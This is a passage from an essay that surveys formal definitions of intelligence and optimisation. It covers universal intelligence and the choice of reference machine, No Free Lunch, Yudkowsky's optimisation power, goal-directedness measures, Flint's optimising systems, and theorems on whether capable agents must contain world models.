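We could instead accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. From their figures, it seems the limit on translator length would also have to be very tight. The machine behind the dogmatic prior in the example needs a translator of only seven bits to imitate the ordinary machine. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs a translator about as long as a description of the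 policy, plus some overhead. A policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description, so the translators between its dogmatic machine and the ordinary one are fairly short. The machine that makes all actions equal is easier to exclude, since its translator needs a bit for every step of the agent's life.

More recent proposals try to manage the choice without claiming that any machine is uniquely right. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone settle on a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. People could still write programs in their favourite languages and translate them for the agreed machine. Using the same machine would give everyone the same numbers, much as using the same unit of length does. Unlike converting metres to feet, though, changing machines may change the order in which agents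 rank.

Another idea, from *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026), is to give every universal machine a weight and predict with the weighted average. But Young proves that any such average is equivalent to using some single universal machine, so the choice of weights is still arbitrary. The advantage is that the predictor can adjust the weights using data. After seeing many sequences from one source, it favours the machines that predicted them well.

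Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, also look to data. They write that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice. The remedy, they suggest, may be to train an approximately universal system on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Using data from our world to set the weights seems the most sensible of these proposals, because it gives a reason to prefer some weights to others. But people would have to decide which sources are interesting, so the measure would lose the independence from any particular culture or species that Legg and Hutter hoped in 2007 to get by basing it on computation.

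### Why favour simplicity at all?

Even if there were a perfectly natural machine, we would still need a reason to give simple environments more weight. Dominitz and Manski see no serious foundation for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They add that science finds simplicity and complexity side by side. Elementary particles combine into molecules, planets and galaxies, and individual people form families, firms and nations. These examples are not a strong argument against Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can produce very intricate results, so a universe full of galaxies and nations might still have a short description.

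Their other argument is better. They cite recent work in learning theory that defends Occam's razor as a good method for learning, without assuming that the truth is simple. A preference for simple hypotheses can help a learner avoid being misled by chance patterns in its data. But universal intelligence uses the razor to decide how much success in each environment counts toward an agent's score, and a justification for how agents should learn doesn't automatically justify scoring them this way.

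Dominitz and Manski prefer decision theory, which has two steps. The decision maker first discards any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, then chooses among the remaining actions. There is near-consensus on the first step but not on how to do the second. If we treat whole policies as the actions and all computable environments as the possibilities, Leike and Hutter's Pareto optimality result means that the first step discards nothing. The comparison of agents then depends entirely on the disputed second step, where Legg and Hutter use their weights.

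### No Free Lunch

Giving all environments equal weight, which might seem fairer than favouring simple ones, can make different strategies score the same. Equal weights are impossible for infinitely many environments, but they are possible for a finite set. Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a coin, and a searcher wants to find a coin by opening as few boxes as possible. There are eight possible arrangements, all weighted equally. If the first box opened is empty, four arrangements remain, and whichever box the searcher opens next contains a coin in two of them, so every order of search does equally well on average.

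David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general version of this in 1997, the No Free Lunch theorem. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) states the theorem as the result that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible cost functions, the rules that score how good each option is. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence is fitted to worlds with regularities, not to every possible problem. The paper makes this point because the theorem can look like an argument against any formal definition of intelligence. If intelligence is above-average performance on unknown problems, the theorem seems to imply that nothing has it.

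The theorem applies only if the set of problems includes every reshuffling of each problem in it, with equal weight. A coin lost at home is more likely to be in the sofa than on the roof, so a searcher who starts with the sofa does better on average. Legg and Hutter's weights are also unequal, so the theorem doesn't rule out one agent scoring higher than another. But it does show that without unequal weights, AIXI would do no better on average than an agent that acted at random. The weights that give AIXI the highest score depend on the reference machine.

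### Are people general?

The same issue came up about human beings in a public argument in December 2025. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it meets. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately like this.

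LeCun and three co-authors answered in a longer paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we don't notice other tasks because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that beats him. Hassabis had drawn a different lesson from chess, finding it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game, along with science and the 747.

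Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing two ideas, because they think people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if a brain with unlimited memory could learn anything, real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

This fraction is a poor measure of how general people are. A rule that answers yes or no to every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts is a list of about a million answers. Fewer than one in a thousand of these lists can be shortened by more than ten bits, so nearly all the rules have no pattern and can only be learned by memorising them. Someone who can't do that lacks storage rather than intelligence. Counting all problems equally, as the No Free Lunch theorem does, therefore gives most of the weight to problems that intelligence doesn't help solve.

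Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. A program that tried every possible program in order of length could also learn a great deal with unlimited time, but it would be useless in practice. His distinction between the two words is still fair. *Response to Blake Richards*, a forum post, draws the distinction by comparing the remark that Boston has nice weather in general, which allows for rainy days, with a general proof in mathematics, which allows no exceptions. People could be general in the first sense but not the second.

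Goldfeder and colleagues also reject universal intelligence itself as "not feasible". They argue that a system with finite energy can't be good at infinitely many tasks, because if it divided its energy among them, each would get almost nothing. This objection isn't decisive, because the measure doesn't require high performance everywhere. It gives a score to any agent, however limited, and nearly all of that score comes from a finite set of simple environments. An agent can also use one method of learning for many tasks, so it doesn't need a separate supply of energy for each. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but warn that it can hurt when they conflict.

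They would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks, including tasks that people can't do, as long as the tasks are useful. Requiring usefulness excludes the patternless problems without relying on program length. But they deliberately leave open what makes a task useful, and mention economic value and social agreement as candidates. Two people who disagreed about usefulness could rank the same two systems in opposite orders, as can also happen when two different reference machines are used.

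## Is intelligence the power to steer outcomes?

Universal intelligence scores an agent by its rewards, so someone has to turn the goal into numbers and build them into the environment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed judging intelligence by outcomes in the world instead. If you think someone is intelligent and you know what they want, you expect them to get it or something close to it, even if you can't predict how. His measure, optimisation power, is how far a system moves outcomes up its preference ordering compared with chance.

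### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) sets out the calculation. First, rank all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them. Then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total number of outcomes. This gives the chance that a random choice would have done as well. Finally, take the negative logarithm to base 2:

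optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose a town has 1,024 houses to rent, and a family moves into the one it likes best. Only one house in 1,024 is that good, so the result counts as 10 bits. If the family had got its 64th choice, 64 of the 1,024 houses, or 1/16, would have been at least as good, and the result would have counted as 4 bits. Each extra bit halves the share. Yudkowsky notes in an earlier essay, *Optimization* (2008), that 20 bits is enough to hit a one-in-a-million target.

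An outcome can be highly optimised without being the best one possible. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Some cars are faster and safer, but almost every other arrangement of the same atoms would not be a vehicle.

The measure needs only a ranking of outcomes, not a number for how good each one is, which helps in comparing agents that want different things. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that multiplying all of an agent's ratings by five doesn't change its preferences, so average ratings can't show which of two agents is more intelligent. If one family gives its favourite house 10 points and another gives its favourite 1,000, each scores 10 bits for getting its favourite.

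However, the score depends on how we count the outcomes. Suppose the 1,024 houses are on 16 streets, and the family's favourite is the only house on Lake Road. If we list the outcomes by street, the family got the best of 16, which is worth 4 bits instead of 10. Both counts are valid, but the first compares the family with somebody who picks a street at random, and the second with somebody who picks a house at random. Yudkowsky's definition requires a measure on the outcomes, which is a rule for how much each one counts, but it doesn't specify which measure to use. One reader suggested weighting outcomes by the length of the shortest program that produces them, but that would bring back the problem of choosing a reference machine.

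A single outcome also can't distinguish power from luck. A lottery player has about one chance in 14 million of matching six numbers out of 49, so a winning ticket scores nearly 24 bits. Yudkowsky argues that highly optimised outcomes are strong evidence of something optimising, because they would be very improbable otherwise. A reader objected that the strength of this evidence also depends on what an optimiser would have achieved. If any optimiser in the area would have reached 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there isn't one. The objection is correct, because under Bayes' rule the evidence depends on how probable the outcome is with an optimiser as well as without one.

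Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* also pointed out in comments that more bits don't always mean a harder problem. One reader compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. In the second, the digits must make a pleasant song when played as an audio file. Only two outputs solve the first task, all zeros and all ones, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more outputs are pleasant songs, so a song scores fewer bits. But the second task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

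Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program immediately. A searcher who tried outputs at random and learned only whether each was right would find the first task harder than the second. This is true, but it means optimisation power measures how hard a target is for blind search, and intelligent systems rarely search blindly. Yudkowsky accepts that the measure doesn't match what impresses people. He thinks impressiveness is a complicated idea that depends on human abilities, and that it can be built from optimisation power, which is a simpler quantity.

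### What the other words exclude

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as optimisation power alone. The word "optimization" is meant to exclude things that have large effects without steering towards an outcome. An asteroid could destroy a city, but it wouldn't correct its path if somebody pushed it off course.

Requiring intelligence to be cross-domain excludes specialists. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter of an online book, repeats Yudkowsky's example of bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither builds what the other does, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could steer a chessboard towards positions where it won, but Kasparov could have stopped it by kicking the computer off the table, which Deep Blue couldn't model.

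The word "efficient" excludes success that comes from having more resources. If Bill Gates gave you ten billion dollars, you could achieve many more of your goals, but you wouldn't be more intelligent. It also keeps natural selection from counting as more intelligent than an engineer, because natural selection took billions of years to produce the bee. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) therefore adopts "optimization power divided by resources used" as an imprecise working definition. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.

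One reader's example shows how hard it is to separate intelligence from resources. Suppose a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now steer the world much further than Einstein could, and he does it through what he knows, not through strength or social status. We could call the password a resource and divide his power to steer outcomes by it, but then we would need a reason not to treat everything Einstein learned at university the same way.

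The opposite case is a brilliant AI with cameras and microphones but no way of affecting anything. It steers nothing, so its optimisation power is zero. A defender can again appeal to dispositions, and score the AI by what it would achieve if it could act on the world. That is sensible, but the score then depends on which means of acting we imagine giving it.

John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Under this definition, money and muscles don't count as intelligence, and a disconnected machine can still be intelligent. But the definition provides no way to measure the computational part separately from the rest. To apply it, we would also need to know already which things have goals.

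### How can an observer tell what a system wants?

The AI researcher Rich Sutton took up that last problem in a 2016 essay, described in Matuschak's notes on *Rich Sutton – The Definition of Intelligence*. He drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that whether a system has a goal depends on the relationship between the system and whoever is trying to understand it. A system has a goal when it is more useful to understand it in terms of its outcomes than its mechanism. People living in a house find it more useful to think of their thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at 20 degrees, but a technician repairing it needs to think about its switches and wires.

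Yudkowsky makes the idea more exact by using message length. Treating something as having a goal is worthwhile if describing the goal shortens the total description of what happens. Suppose a cat starts from a different garden on each of 20 evenings and always ends up on the same doorstep, out of 1,024 possible places. Listing where it ended up takes 10 bits per evening, or 200 bits in all. If describing a cat that wants to be on that doorstep takes 40 bits, the description becomes 160 bits shorter. After only three evenings, the list would take 30 bits, so stating the goal would make the description longer.

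A goal also has to do better than any simpler explanation. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to suppose that it wants to, because "it always lands heads" is just as good. We could also say that the cat always ends up on the doorstep, but the goal helps us predict what it will do when things change. If a neighbour shuts the gate on its usual route, we can expect the cat to find another way round, although we may not know which. Yudkowsky thinks a goal is the better explanation when we can disturb a system and still predict where it will end up, even though we can't predict its steps in detail. For instance, it is much easier for a person playing Deep Blue to predict that it will win than to predict any of its moves.

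On this view, whether something has goals depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of people as having goals, because it could predict their brains the way we predict the parts of a machine. This would be awkward for a definition of intelligence, since people wouldn't become less intelligent because something had learned to predict them. A defender could reply that the goals are still there for any observer who finds them useful, but then the definition has to specify which observer it means.

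Hanson also pointed out that we could explain any behaviour as optimising some set of preferences. A man who falls downstairs achieves exactly what he wants if he wants to fall in just that way. Hanson added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice, and Yudkowsky explained why. Most things we describe as having goals keep them for longer than we watch, and things of the same kind often have similar goals. If we infer a goal from one occasion, the next can therefore show that we were wrong. The man on the stairs has no such stable goal, and describing his supposed wish in full would take as long as describing the fall.

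This method works only if we can discover the goal, but people seem able to recognise the work of an intelligence without knowing its goal. If we found a machine on another planet, with gears that meshed perfectly and cables that carried huge currents without resistance, we could tell that it had been designed even if we didn't know what it was for. Yudkowsky explains this by arguing that many different goals lead to the same smaller problems. Almost anyone who generates electricity in one place and uses it in another would want good cables, so we can judge how well the cables work without knowing what the electricity is for.

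The explanation requires the aliens' goals to have some order. If they wanted something new and random every second, durable metal would be no use to them, and we couldn't distinguish their machines from rubble. We also have to know what nature can do unaided. A salt crystal with twelve five-sided faces would be strong evidence of design, but only to someone who knew that salt normally forms cubes. Even then, the evidence points to an optimising process that may not be intelligent, because natural selection also produces intricate parts that work well together.

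### Two measures of goal-directedness

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned Dennett's idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They consider two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device explanation gives a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs. An agent explanation gives a goal and predicts that the system will act to achieve it. Each kind includes many hypotheses, and simpler ones start out more probable. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, with its behaviour as the only evidence.

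Suppose a robot moves right across a grid until it reaches a lamp. The device explanation, "move right", and the agent explanation, "get to the lamp", predict the same steps, so the observations don't favour either. Then somebody moves the lamp, and the robot turns towards it. If the device explanation gave this turn a probability of 1/100 and the agent explanation 9/10, the odds shift by a factor of 90 in favour of the agent explanation. A more complicated device explanation might also have predicted the turn, but its longer description would have given it a lower starting probability. Orseau and his co-authors tried the method on objects moving around simple grids like this one.

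The result is the probability that the system is an agent, not a measure of how strongly it pursues its goal. A clumsy robot that always heads roughly towards the lamp could have a probability near 1 of being an agent. Like universal intelligence, this probability depends on the language we use to measure simplicity.

Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed a measure of degree in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it has a certain goal than by supposing that it acts at random. The goal-based prediction assumes that the system favours actions that serve the goal, but is otherwise as random as possible. How strongly it favours them is adjustable, and the measure uses whatever strength fits best. With one choice among n actions, the score is the average value of

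log₂ p(a) − log₂(1/n),

where p(a) is the probability that the goal-based prediction gave to the action the system took.

Suppose a mouse reaches a fork in a tunnel, with cheese on the left or right at even odds. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, we can predict its choice with certainty from its goal, while a random guess would be right half the time, so the score is 1 bit. The score falls to 0.28 bits if the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and to zero if it chooses at random. MacDermott and his co-authors also tested the measure in a small simulated world, where the score fell as they made the agent take more random actions.

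When nobody knows the goal, we can search a set of possible goals and use the one that best predicts behavior. If the set includes every possible preference about the mouse's own movements, a mouse that always turns left gets the top score, because it might like turning left. This is Hanson's problem again, and a researcher has to avoid it by limiting the candidates, for example to goals concerning the cheese. The score also depends on how we count the options, because the highest possible score for one choice among n options is log₂ n bits. If we described the mouse's options as 16 paths instead of two directions, a mouse that always took the single best path could score 4 bits instead of 1.

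Neither measure shows whether a system is good at anything difficult. The mouse at the fork gets a perfect score for an easy task, and a chess player who tries hard to win but often blunders gets a lower one. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) separates effort from ability. The researchers tested how well language models could do the parts of a task, estimated from this how well each model could do the whole task if it fully used its abilities, and compared the estimate with what the model actually did. Most models fell short of what they were capable of. Their goal-directedness was fairly consistent from task to task, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect. Anyone using a goal-based definition of intelligence would have to decide whether a system that could do better but doesn't is less intelligent or only less motivated.

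### Bottle caps and livers

All these methods judge a system from outside. Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, argues that this can't be enough. He considers definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. A bottle cap seems to satisfy such a definition, because without it the water would spill or evaporate, and a randomly altered cap would probably leak. But the cap is a rigid object that somebody else designed to keep the water in, and it isn't trying to do so itself.

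Filan admits that the example isn't decisive against Yudkowsky, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than any description of its goals. He is uneasy about this reply, because a system that pursues a goal badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its program, should surely still count as an optimiser.

His other example is harder to dismiss. A man's liver is complicated, and if it failed, he would die and stop earning money. Hardly anything else the liver could do would make him richer. By the same reasoning, the liver is optimising his bank balance, which is absurd.

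One reader replied to Filan that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of acting on it, and tend to choose the better one. A bottle cap fails this test because it senses nothing and has only one way to behave. The liver responds to the blood but not to its owner's bank balance, so it doesn't optimise the bank balance. Another reader compared an ordinary cap with a superintelligent one that has robotic arms and is determined to stay on the bottle. The superintelligent cap would stay on despite a much wider range of attempts to remove it. Both replies improve on the definition Filan attacked because they consider how a system would respond to different situations, not only what would happen if the system weren't there.

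Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that comparing the world with and without a system can also miss real optimisers. Suppose a robot keeps a room tidy, while a second robot waits in a cupboard to take over if the first one fails. The room would be just as tidy without the first robot, but the first robot is the one tidying it. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments about people who are responsible for what they do although they could not have done otherwise.

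Filan would prefer a definition that we could check by reading a program, without running it. He wants engineers to notice if an AI system they are training begins to optimise for something of its own. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

### Flint's optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as a whole physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so after disturbances. This definition avoids the question of which part is doing the optimising. Builders, bricks and a plan in a sealed chamber form an optimising system. If somebody knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it up again in the morning. Rolling billiard balls are not an optimising system, because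 moving one of them changes where they all end up.

Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly changes it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2. If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it continues from the new value and can still reach 1.414. It doesn't reach 1.414 from every value, though Flint describes this as working for any number the computer can store. If the new value is −1, the program ends at −1.414, which is also a square root of 2. If the new value is 100, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the estimate grows without limit. This doesn't undermine the definition, since Flint accepts that every optimizing system reaches its target from only a limited range of starting points.

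Optimising systems can differ in three ways. Robustness is the range of disturbances a system can recover from. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley recovers from a push but not from a wall in its way, whereas a capable robot could lift the ball over the wall. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part it acts on. The robot and the ball divide clearly. A tree doesn't, but it is still robust enough that it will often grow back even from a stump. Retargetability is how easily a tiny change could give the system a different target. Changing a few bits of memory might make the robot carry the ball to the top of the valley, but no such change would make the ball roll there by itself.

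Flint argues that a capped bottle is not an optimising system because its set of target states is no smaller than its basin. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the system doesn't move towards anything. If a drop gets out, nothing brings it back. The liver is part of an optimising system made up of the man and the economy he earns money in. The optimising belongs to that whole system, so asking whether the liver does it is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

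The answer about the bottle cap is convincing, but the one about the liver is less so, because we often want to know which part of a system is responsible. If someone moves the man to another town, he looks for a new job, which seems a good reason to say that he, rather than his liver, is trying to make money. Flint's own idea of retargetability could help. Persuading the man to give away his savings would redirect the whole system, while most changes to his liver would only make him ill.

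Flint and Yudkowsky also identify optimisation differently. Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the outcome was, and Flint at whether the system would still have reached it after a disturbance. By Yudkowsky's measure, the lottery winner has 24 bits of optimisation power, but she would have lost if somebody had swapped one ball in the machine, so by Flint's definition she and the lottery are not an optimising system. For Flint, the ball in the valley is a weak optimising system, although Yudkowsky would say that gravity explains its behaviour without any goals.

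Flint's definition still requires some way of counting, because the targets have to be few compared with the basin. Flint uses this requirement to exclude the universe as a whole. The universe is moving towards complete disorder, but nearly all possible arrangements of its matter are already close to that, so the target is almost as large as the basin. If arrangements were counted so that ordered ones made up most of the total, the universe would be a strong optimising system. *Defining optimization*, a research agenda, lists finding an accepted formal definition as an open problem.

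## Does achieving goals require understanding?

If achieving goals always required understanding one's surroundings, goal-based and understanding-based definitions would pick out nearly the same systems, and it would hardly matter which we used. The hotel guest who counts to ten by rote achieves a goal without understanding the shower, but perhaps only because showers are easy to control. Several theorems are meant to show that harder or more varied tasks require a model.

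### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A regulator keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, as a greenhouse controller does when the weather changes. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that a good regulator must model the system it controls, which designers had treated as optional. They concluded that the brain, too, must model its environment.

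Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves lower entropy. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. They called this function from states to actions a model of the system.

Suppose a greenhouse controller always responds the same way to the same conditions, except on mild days, which are half of all days. On half of the mild days it opens the vent, and the temperature settles at 18 degrees. On all other days the temperature settles at 20. The outcome is 20 degrees on three-quarters of days and 18 on the rest, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If the controller kept the vent shut on every mild day, the entropy would fall to zero. In general, moving probability from a less common outcome to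 a more common one lowers the entropy, so an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes from the same state. It may still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but this has no benefit, and without it the regulator's action is a function of the state.

Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators aren't models in this sense, and called them unnecessarily complex. So even by their own account, the word "every" in their title is too strong. A more serious problem is that their definition counts constant functions as models. For example, if the best policy is always to keep the vent shut, a nail that holds it shut counts as a model of the weather.

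The proof also assumes that the regulator responds directly to the system's true state, so it never has to infer anything from evidence. And low entropy doesn't make outcomes good, since a greenhouse that freezes every night has an entropy of zero. The forum post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the main theorem correct but trivial, which seems fair.

### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked when a regulator must build a model, and not merely behave as if it had built one. In his version of the theorem, set out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the regulator receives information in two parts. It stores something after receiving the first part, and acts after receiving the second, which determines the problem it has to solve.

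Suppose a mountain guide reads her instruments in the evening and writes herself a note. In the morning her clients tell her what they want to do, and she has only the note to go by. If they always want to climb the same ridge, which is worth trying when the chance of rain is below 30%, she only needs to write "yes" or "no". But they might instead choose from many outings, each with its own limit, from 5% for a rock face to 80% for a walk in the woods. With enough outings, any two chances of rain will call for different decisions about at least one of them, so she has to write down the chance of rain itself. If the note must also be as short as possible, she will leave out the instrument readings.

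Wentworth proved the general version. If a regulator acts optimally, stores as little as possible and faces a rich enough set of problems, then what it stores is equivalent to the probabilities it should give to the system's possible states, based on the evidence. This is a much better sense of "model" than Conant and Ashby's, but the conditions are demanding. For example, a guide with a large notebook doesn't have to store as little as possible, because she could copy out every reading and decide in the morning. If the system's state is only tomorrow's weather, her note supports a prediction, which Thórisson and colleagues rank as the weakest evidence of understanding.

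*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proved a version that covers every good regulator, but it claims only that an observer can consistently interpret the regulator as having beliefs. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 23, and off only when it is between 21 and 25. An observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 23. When the sensor reads 23 and the heater switches off, the belief changes to "between 21 and 25", which is consistent with the reading.

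An interpretation like this exists for anything that keeps itself or its surroundings within set limits, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its supposed belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's beliefs, which change with each clue. They also stress that the interpretation depends partly on the observer. If even a doorstop has a model in this sense, the theorem can't show that success requires understanding.

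### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The test in more recent theorems is harder, because an outsider must be able to work out how the environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that still do well after someone interferes with the causes in their environment.

For example, suppose an agent gets a point for guessing correctly whether a lamp will be lit. We tell it that somebody will turn the switch on with probability q and otherwise remove the bulb. A good guesser will say "lit" whenever that is more likely than not. If its guess changes when q passes 0.625, we can infer that turning on the switch lights the lamp 80% of the time, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. By trying many mixtures of changes and noting where the agent's guesses flip, we can work out which variables affect which, and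 how strongly, for everything that influences its payoff.

An agent that falls slightly short of optimal yields an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with a causal model can work out a good policy after any such change. So for these tasks, the information in a causal model is both necessary and sufficient for finding a good policy.

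The theorem has important restrictions. The agent's decision can't affect the part of the environment that determines its payoff, so the theorem could cover guessing about a lamp but not turning a shower tap. The agent must also cope with a very large range of changes, and the best decision must depend on what the environment is like. Even then, there are rare exceptions. For example, an agent that maximises its average payoff can ignore a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but not its average.

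In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions change the environment. They keep the environment's rules fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent is competent to depth n if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal.

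The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how reliable a sticky button is. We ask a robot to press it 100 times. The robot succeeds if it raises its left hand first and the button works at most k times, or if it raises its right hand first and the button works more than k times. A competent robot will choose the option with the better odds, or one nearly as good. As we increase k, it will switch from raising its right hand to raising its left. If it switches at around k = 70, the button works about 70% of the time. Similar questions about every action in every state give a complete model of the environment.

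If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The goal with 100 presses has a depth of 201, because the first action counts as one step and each press and its result together count as two. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.05. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. A robot with only a tenth of the best possible success rate would still reveal the probability to within about 0.015 if it could handle goals with 10,000 presses.

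Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

They also proved that an agent interested only in the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. Its choices can show which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example in which what an agent needs to know depends on its goal. The agent moves along a row of five squares, steps to the left and right sometimes fail, and a step off either end returns it to the middle. If its goal is to reach the middle, it can succeed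 without knowing how reliable either step is. If its goal is to reach an end and then return to the middle on the first attempt, it should head in the more reliable direction, and its choice reveals which direction that is.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. Agents that randomise must still learn about their environment, but the model we can recover from them is less accurate. Partial observation also creates a need for memory. Nayebi, in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), shows that to do well on average, agents need something like beliefs about what they can't see. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) examines when situations that look alike have no best action in common. For example, a driver at two identical junctions needs to remember which is which if she should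 turn left at one and right at the other, but not if left is correct at both.

Even capable agents can do without some knowledge. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that agents may need an accurate model only of the steps that determine success. Richens and colleagues say that pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. For example, if a barometer and the weather always change together, an agent can pursue its goals without knowing which affects the other. It would need to know if someone tampered with the barometer.

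These results are limited mainly by their definition of a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, since people use the term for everything from learned simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues mean the probabilities of what follows each action. They prove that the agent's policy contains this information, but they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan. Someone could learn how reliable the button is by watching the robot's hands, and so build their own model, without learning whether the robot has a model that it uses.

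### Success without understanding

Legg and Hutter describe an environment in which success requires no understanding. The agent's actions and observations are related in complicated ways, but the agent receives the maximum reward whatever it does, so an agent that does nothing performs as well as AIXI.

The palace example shows that success in a single environment needn't involve understanding, but it is weak evidence about success in general. Every agent earns the same reward in the palace, so it can't raise one agent's universal intelligence above another's. The theorems also exclude such cases, because Richens and Everitt require the best decision to depend on the environment, and Wentworth requires problems with different best answers. Someone who thinks success requires understanding could also argue that the dinner guest hasn't achieved anything.

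Fixed habits are harder to dismiss, because some of them succeed where other policies fail. When two fair coins are tossed, a player who always guesses one head out of superstition does as well as a statistician. A machine that alternates blindly gets the highest possible score in a game from Legg and Hutter that rewards an agent for changing its action every time.

Conant and Ashby's example of a cow shows that even complicated habits may involve no understanding. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat. This works whatever caused the cooling, but only after the temperature has fallen. The cow's skin can also detect cold air, so when someone blows icy air past it, its blood gets warmer without cooling first. The second mechanism is better because it responds to the cause of the cooling, but it is still automatic, and we wouldn't say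 it gives the cow an understanding of wind.

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because an agent that can look at a room again doesn't need to store a description of it. According to *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026), Brooks thought perception and action were enough for intelligence, and internal models only made it more practical.

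Bacteria may be another example. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says that biologists describe *E. coli* as using an internal model to make decisions, but their mathematical descriptions of it are simple dynamical equations. If those equations predict everything the bacterium does, saying it makes decisions may be only a convenient summary.

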